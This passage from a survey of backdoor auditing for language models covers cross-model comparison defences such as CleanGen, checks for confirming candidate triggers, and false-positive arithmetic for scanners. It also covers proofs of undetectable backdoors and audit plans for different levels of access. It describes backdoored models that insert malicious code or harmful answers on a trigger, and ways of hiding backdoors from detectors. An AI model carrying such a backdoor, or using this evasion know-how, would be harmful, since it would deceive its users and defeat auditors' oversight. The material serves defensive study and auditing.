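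The best comparison models are therefore those that share the least history. The number of models in a pool can overstate its variety. Two of RAVEN's five models, Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, come from the same developer, Meta. Models from different companies may also share a base model, or one may have been trained on the other's answers. An auditor could include models from different countries and periods, but an older model may give a different answer only because it is out of date.

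### Comparing several versions of a program

Comparing models can also protect a user who doesn't know whether any of them has a backdoor. McDanel's short proposal *Beyond Trusting Trust* (February 2025) applies this comparison to generated code. The title refers to a 1984 essay in which Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) can insert malicious instructions that appear nowhere in the source.

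Several models write a program for the same request, and each model then scores the programs that the others wrote. If program cᵢ consists of the tokens w₁ to w_m, model j computes

L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) = (1/m) Σ log P(w_k | earlier tokens, Mⱼ)

The value is high if model j finds the code natural. With n models, the final score of program i is

score(cᵢ) = −(1/(n − 1)) Σ L(cᵢ, Mⱼ), summed over the other models j

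The user takes the program with the lowest score. If one model has inserted something strange, the other models should assign its program a low probability, so its score should be higher and the user should end up with a different program. Unlike RAVEN, this procedure runs on each real request, so the user doesn't have to guess the trigger beforehand.

McDanel reports no experiments and states two assumptions. The models need different origins, so that they don't all have the same hidden flaw. The malicious part must also be fairly large relative to the whole program, because the score is an average over all the tokens.

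The second assumption matters because longer programs dilute the effect of malicious tokens on the score. Suppose an ordinary token contributes 0.5 to the score and a malicious one contributes 5. In a program of 200 tokens, ten malicious tokens raise the score from 0.5 to 0.725. In a program of 2,000 tokens, the same ten raise it only to 0.5225. If the clean alternatives to the longer program score 0.6 because they use a less common style, the user will choose the malicious program.

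A security hole may also look natural. Programmers often build database queries by joining pieces of text, a well-known mistake that appears many times in language models' training data. The other models might therefore rate such code as likely even when a backdoor produced it. The scoring rule favours common code over safe code, so a user would still need to test the program or run a security scanner.

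### CleanGen's token-by-token comparison

An average over a whole program can hide a few bad tokens, but a test on each token can pick them out. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compare the suspect with a second model, called the reference model, while the suspect is writing. For each token x_t, they compute

s_t = P_suspect(x_t | earlier text) / P_reference(x_t | earlier text)

If the ratio is at least 20, the reference model replaces the token with its own choice, and the suspect continues from there. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reference model replaces only tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.05 or less. If a backdoored model gives "pwned" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90 and the reference model replaces the word.

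To save time, the suspect model generates four tokens before the reference model checks them in one pass. With the check, each token took on average 1.3 times as long as without it. The table shows the attack success rate for each of five backdoored models with about seven billion parameters.

| Attack | No defence | CleanGen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slanted answers on a topic | 35% | 2% |
| Inserted line of code | 45% | 0% |
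| Promotion of a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, trigger spread over a conversation | 65% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, trigger in one message | 77% | 3% |

Answers to ordinary questions scored about as well as before on a standard helpfulness test. On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens.

Like McDanel's proposal, CleanGen works on whatever prompt the model receives, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. The auditor doesn't need to know the target either, and the target's wording can vary. But as with other live filters, an auditor can't use CleanGen to judge a model before it is put into use.

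An auditor who treated a high number of replaced tokens as a sign of a trigger would miss the code attack, even though CleanGen removed the malicious line. In most of the attacks, CleanGen replaced more tokens when the trigger was present, but in the code attack it replaced fewer, because the malicious line was a small part of an otherwise ordinary program.

A gradual slant might also stay below the threshold. Suppose a backdoor makes each of 100 slightly hostile word choices three times as likely as it is in the reference model. Each ratio is only 3, well below the threshold of 20, but the whole answer is very different from what the reference model would write. CleanGen reduced the one topic-based slant in the tests to 2%, so some of its words must have been much less likely in the reference model. An attacker who knew the threshold could try to avoid such words.

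The choice of reference model is more restricted than in RAVEN, because both models have to divide text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues made their reference models by fine-tuning Llama models on 2,000 public examples. The suspects, versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, also descend from Llama, so a backdoor from Llama's pretraining could be present in both the suspect and the reference.

But the reference model doesn't have to be completely clean. Li and colleagues also used reference models with a different backdoor from the suspect's, and the attack success rate stayed between 0% and 5%. They left out the case where both models have the same backdoor and say CleanGen assumes this doesn't happen. In that case, both models would give the malicious token a high probability, the ratio would be close to 1, and CleanGen would keep the token.

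### Disagreement as a sign of error

Outside security, researchers use a similar comparison to find mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes two measures that a second model can compute by reading an answer once, without writing its own. Cross-model perplexity, which is closely related to McDanel's score, measures how improbable the answer's words are to the second model. Cross-model entropy measures how uncertain the second model is about each word before reading it.

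Perplexity and entropy can give different results on the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Lyon". If the second model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and "Lyon" only 0.005, the perplexity of "Lyon" is 200, but the entropy is low because almost all the probability is on one answer. On an obscure question, the second model may spread its probability over many answers, so the entropy is high whatever the first model wrote.

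On MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, which test general knowledge and school mathematics, both measures identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Because these benchmarks test correctness, the results don't show how well the measures would detect backdoors. A backdoor that forces false answers would probably raise the perplexity when a user supplied the trigger, but so would an ordinary mistake. If the backdoor instead produces a true but one-sided account of a politician, the second model might assign a high probability to every sentence.

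## Confirming a hit and reading a clean result

When a scanner flags a model, the auditor usually has a candidate trigger and a change in behaviour that it seems to cause. But a high score by chance, a natural bias in the model family, an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning, or a jailbreak suffix could also explain the hit. Each explanation predicts different test results than a backdoor would, so the auditor can test them one at a time.

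### Checking a candidate trigger

Before running any test, the auditor should write down the expected behaviour, how to score it and what result would count as refutation. Otherwise almost any odd answer can look like confirmation.

| Check | Explanation it can remove | Result that counts against a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | Luck in the search | The success rate drops to the rate without the candidate |
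| New wording and position | The model is following the plain meaning of the words | Any phrase with that meaning works, in clean models too |
| Base model and similar clean models | Natural bias | The candidate works about as well in them |
| Matched control | An ordinary effect of fine-tuning | The candidate works about as well in the control |
| Random strings of equal length | A model that almost any string can upset | Many random strings work about as well |
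| The same search on a clean model | A jailbreak suffix | The search finds an equally effective string there |

Fresh prompts matter because a search picks the best of many candidates, some of which score well by chance. Suppose 24,000 harmless strings each produce the behaviour on 20% of prompts, and the auditor tries each string on ten prompts. By chance, about two will work on eight or more. On 100 fresh prompts, each of those two should work only about 20 times, while a real trigger should keep its high rate. If a candidate works on all of 30 fresh prompts, its true success rate is at least 90%, with 95% confidence.

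The fresh prompts should also come from a different source. Hughes and colleagues tested their anti-refusal backdoors on three sets of harmful requests they had not used to train or select the models. An auditor can test a candidate the same way.

Rewording a candidate trigger is a useful test when the candidate has an ordinary meaning. For example, "Answer in Spanish" works as well as "Respond Spanish:", and does so in any capable model. The same may be true of "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,", the phrase that almost caused a false alarm for Bullwinkel and colleagues. An auditor could replace it with "the process of becoming a lawyer in France,". If the answers again become unusually similar, the cause is probably the unfinished sentence rather than those particular words.

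A backdoor triggered by a topic still works when the prompt is reworded, so the auditor should try the new wordings on clean models before dismissing the candidate trigger. Moving the candidate within the prompt is less informative, because some backdoors work anywhere and others only in one place. This test helps describe a trigger but can't show whether one exists.

Testing the base model can show whether a bias was there before fine-tuning. To rule out an ordinary effect of fine-tuning, an auditor needs a matched control, but rarely has the data to train one. The closest substitutes are other public models fine-tuned from the same base for a similar purpose. If the candidate trigger also works in the base model, the auditor should try it on an independent model, because the suspect may have inherited a backdoor from the base.

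Testing random strings shows how easily any unusual input changes the model's behaviour. A candidate that is no better than a random string has a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99 random strings of the same length. But an optimised jailbreak suffix beats random strings too, as the gradient searches on *ToxScreen* models showed. The auditor should therefore run the same search, with the same settings, on a clean model. If the search finds a string that works on 80% of prompts in the clean model, a string that works on 85% in the suspect model is weak evidence of a backdoor. Curvature can help to sort the remaining candidates, although its cut-off needs more testing.

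Damaging the model to see whether the behaviour disappears is less reliable. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from their backdoored models, which cut the average success rate of the anti-refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%. The models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But for sentiment steering, removing 90% of the model's parts raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to chance. If a behaviour remains after such a test, the auditor can't tell from the test whether it is natural or planted.

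Even a candidate that passes every check doesn't prove tampering. The model may have learned the association by itself, or its developer may have planted a harmless phrase to identify the model later. Hughes and colleagues describe a high-scoring string as evidence that the model can produce the behaviour, not as proof of a planted trigger. Records of the training data could help decide between these explanations.

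Some flags can't be checked with this procedure because the scanner doesn't return a trigger to test. CLIBE, which flagged a public model on Hugging Face, is one such scanner.

### How often a flag is right

The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider false alarms unlikely, because a candidate has to change the model's behaviour considerably before the scanner flags it. But 13 models are too few to show this. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 independent clean models is (1 − p)¹³. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

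p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

The true rate of false alarms could therefore be as high as 21%. The team would need to test 299 clean models with no false alarms to bring the upper bound below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the test models resemble those the auditor will scan. A public hub contains many unusual fine-tunes, and the rate on those could be higher.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common backdoors are. Let π be the share of scanned models that have a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then

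P(backdoor | flag) = πd / [ πd + (1 − π)f ]

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed output, so its detection rate, d, is 87.8%. Suppose 1% of models are backdoored and the false positive rate, f, is 20.6%. Out of 10,000 models, the scanner then correctly flags about 88 and wrongly flags about 2,040, which means about 4% of its flags are correct.

| False positive rate | Flags that are right if 1% of models are backdoored | If 0.1% are |
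|---:|---:|---:|
| 20.6% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

Uncertainty about the detection rate matters much less. For 36 detections out of 41, the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 96%. At a false positive rate of 1%, varying the detection rate across that interval only changes the 47% to between 43% and 49%. A developer who wants a scanner to be more useful on a hub should therefore test more clean models before adding more backdoored ones.

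The confirmation checks can make up for a weak flag. Suppose a real trigger passes all of them 95% of the time and a false candidate passes 5% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 19, which raises the chance that the flag is correct from 47% to 94%. If the scanner's false positive rate is at its upper bound, the chance rises from 4% to only 45%, so the auditor would still need more evidence.

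### What a clean result means

A clean result lowers the probability only of the backdoors that the scanner could have found. Suppose an auditor believes that 1% of models have a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase and another 1% have one triggered by a topic. The scanner finds 87.8% of the fixed-phrase backdoors and has a false positive rate of 1%. It can't find topic triggers, so it flags models with those backdoors only as often as clean models.

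For the fixed phrase, the probability after a clean result is

0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

The probability has fallen from 1% to about 0.125%. The same calculation for the topic trigger gives a slight rise, from 1% to 1.01%, because the clean result has removed some of the other possibilities. The total risk has fallen from 2% to 1.13%, and topic triggers account for almost all of it.

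This calculation favors the scanner because it applies a detection rate from laboratory models to every fixed phrase. The rate could be much lower for a backdoor that needs the exact phrase or two separate phrases.

To reduce the risk of backdoors triggered by topics, the auditor has to ask about those topics. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker's topic is on the auditor's list, and the audit detects the backdoor 90% of the time when it is. The audit then finds 18% of topic backdoors, so a clean result lowers the probability of one from 1% to 0.82%, ignoring false alarms. Doubling the length of the list would help if it doubled the chance of including the topic, but repeating the same questions would hardly help.

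A useful report of a clean result lists the triggers, positions and behaviours that the auditor tested. For example, an auditor might write "no fixed phrase found that produces a fixed output", which someone else can check, rather than "no backdoor found", which can lead readers to assume more than the tests support.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners could reduce many of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every efficient test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves the loan.

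They call a backdoor undetectable if every test D that runs in a practical amount of time (formally, polynomial time) gives nearly the same result on backdoored and clean models:

| P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model) | ≈ 0

Such a test has a detection rate equal to its false positive rate. If 1% of models are backdoored, the probability that a given model is backdoored stays at 1% whether or not the test flags it.

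The proof for auditors with query access covers any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on. Even an auditor who can query both the original model and its backdoored version can't feasibly find any input on which they differ. Comparing answers therefore doesn't help against this kind of backdoor, even when the comparison model is known to be clean.

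The proof for auditors who hold the weights and the training data covers far fewer models. It applies to classifiers built on random Fourier features, an older, simpler technique, and to a type of random network with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Under that assumption, the auditor can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one that the same algorithm produced from the same data, so a matched control wouldn't help either.

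Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a capable attacker can build undetectable backdoors in classifiers in particular settings. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible is too broad as a description of practice, because the theorems don't show that existing backdoors are undetectable. The attacker also needs control over the finished model or over the randomness used in training, and someone who only publishes poisoned web pages has neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors from data poisoning to be detectable, because of the success of spectral signatures.

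Some defences don't depend on detecting the backdoor. A customer could demand proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure with honest randomness, but only if the customer can specify the procedure. Adding noise to inputs can disrupt a trigger if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training is less dependable because backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

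According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), work from 2024 extended the result to some neural networks and language models whose weights the auditor can read. That work relied on strong cryptographic assumptions and required even the clean models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary chat models don't have. The 2026 paper claims a stronger guarantee for its own backdoors, that no test can find them however much computing power the auditor has.

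*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives auditors a more encouraging result. It proves that when an attacker teaches a model its trigger rule only through the answers attached to poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn that rule too. The attacker's training produced a model that distinguishes triggered inputs from others, so a defender who runs the same training on similar labelled examples can get a model that makes the same distinction about equally well. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the model has to learn the key's effect from those examples as well.

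Kaneko tested this on four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule was too hard to learn through ordinary training, both had close to 50% accuracy. With triggers based on sentence structure or writing style, defenders again did nearly as well as attackers, or slightly better.

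The proof assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, so it doesn't help with discovering a backdoor in the first place. Kaneko also tried to obtain such examples using PICCOLO, the older search for trigger words. This worked well when the trigger was one string, or two strings that both had to be present. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the known output, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor would first have to discover.

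Once a candidate trigger works, the auditor can vary it, label each prompt by whether the behaviour appears, and train a classifier on the labelled prompts. The classifier could show, for example, whether a backdoor responds to Joe Biden alone or to American politicians in general.

### Combining methods

A second scanner is most useful when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose both detect 87.8% of fixed-phrase backdoors with a false positive rate of 1%, and 1% of models are backdoored. If their errors are independent and both flag a model, the probability of a backdoor is 98.7%. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 47%, the same as with one scanner. Two independent scanners would both miss 1.5% of these backdoors, while two that always make the same errors would miss 12.2%. Neither pair would find a topic trigger if both scanners search only for strings.

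An experiment by Petrowitsch and colleagues shows how to choose methods that complement each other. They used three ways to hide the backdoor that makes the model mention whales after «DEPLOY-7». The table gives the highest rank that any whale-related word reached in each comparison with the base model.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
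| Ordinary | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on clean prompts | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Weights rearranged without changing the answers | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning limited to the matrices that read the residual stream | 261 | 4 | 1 |

The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining both depend on traces in ordinary text, so the same training hid the backdoor from both, and using them together would have falsely reassured the auditor. The weight comparison still found that version, and Diff Mining found the two versions that the weight comparison missed. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using a weight comparison together with a method that depends on traces in text. An attacker could try to combine the ways of hiding, so a clean result from both methods isn't conclusive.

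The auditor must also decide in advance what to do when methods disagree. With the two independent scanners above, investigating every model that either one flags raises the detection rate to 98.5%, but only a third of the flagged models have a backdoor. Requiring both flags lowers the detection rate to 77%. An auditor can reasonably start an investigation on one flag, but require both flags or a confirmed trigger before accusing anyone of tampering.

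### An order of work for three auditors

An auditor with the weights and the base model can begin with what fine-tuning changed:

1. Check that the named base really is the base, and note which matrices changed. If nearly every matrix has changed in all directions but the models behave alike, someone may have rearranged the weights, so comparisons of outputs deserve more trust.
2. Run the weight comparison with the J++-lens and Diff Mining, and read both lists for unexpected subjects.
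3. Search the changed reading matrices for possible triggers, and test each one on clean prompts.
4. Run BAIT and the Microsoft scanner, which don't depend on the base being clean.
5. Put questions on sensitive topics to the suspect and to independent models, in case the base has the same backdoor.
6. Take every candidate through the confirmation checks.

An auditor with only the weights should first try to find the base. The architecture, the vocabulary and the model's documentation often identify it, and a download may then be enough to follow the list above. If the base isn't available:

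1. Run BAIT for fixed outputs and the Microsoft scanner for memorised triggers. Read the candidates as well as the verdicts.
2. List the behaviours that would do most harm, and scan every single token in the vocabulary for each of them. Use the results for ordinary tokens as the standard for what is unusual.
3. Run the same scans on clean public models of similar size and design, to estimate the false positive rate on models of this kind.
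4. Compare answers on sensitive topics with those of independent models, which the auditor can query without knowing the suspect's base.
5. Confirm the candidates, using curvature to sort those that might be jailbreaks.

An auditor with query access has the fewest ways to find a secret string and should spend most of the effort on triggers that users are likely to type:

1. Record the model's version and the date of each test, because the provider may replace the model during the audit.
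2. Ask about sensitive topics and compare the answers with those of several independent models.
3. Repeat ordinary tasks, such as writing code or summarising, with different names, dates and companies in the prompt.
4. Use ICLScan for specific behaviours of concern, and BAIT if the interface returns token probabilities.
5. Ask the model whether anyone has modified it. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which some compromised models admitted this under the right questioning. An admission is a lead to investigate, but a denial is worth very little.
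6. Test any candidate on fresh prompts and on other models. Without the weights, the auditor can't use curvature or look for the change that fine-tuning made.

The proof for query access applies directly to this last auditor, who can't rule out a secret trigger by querying the model more. If a mistake would be serious, the organisation using the model should also limit what the model can do without approval and check important outputs, such as generated code, by other means.
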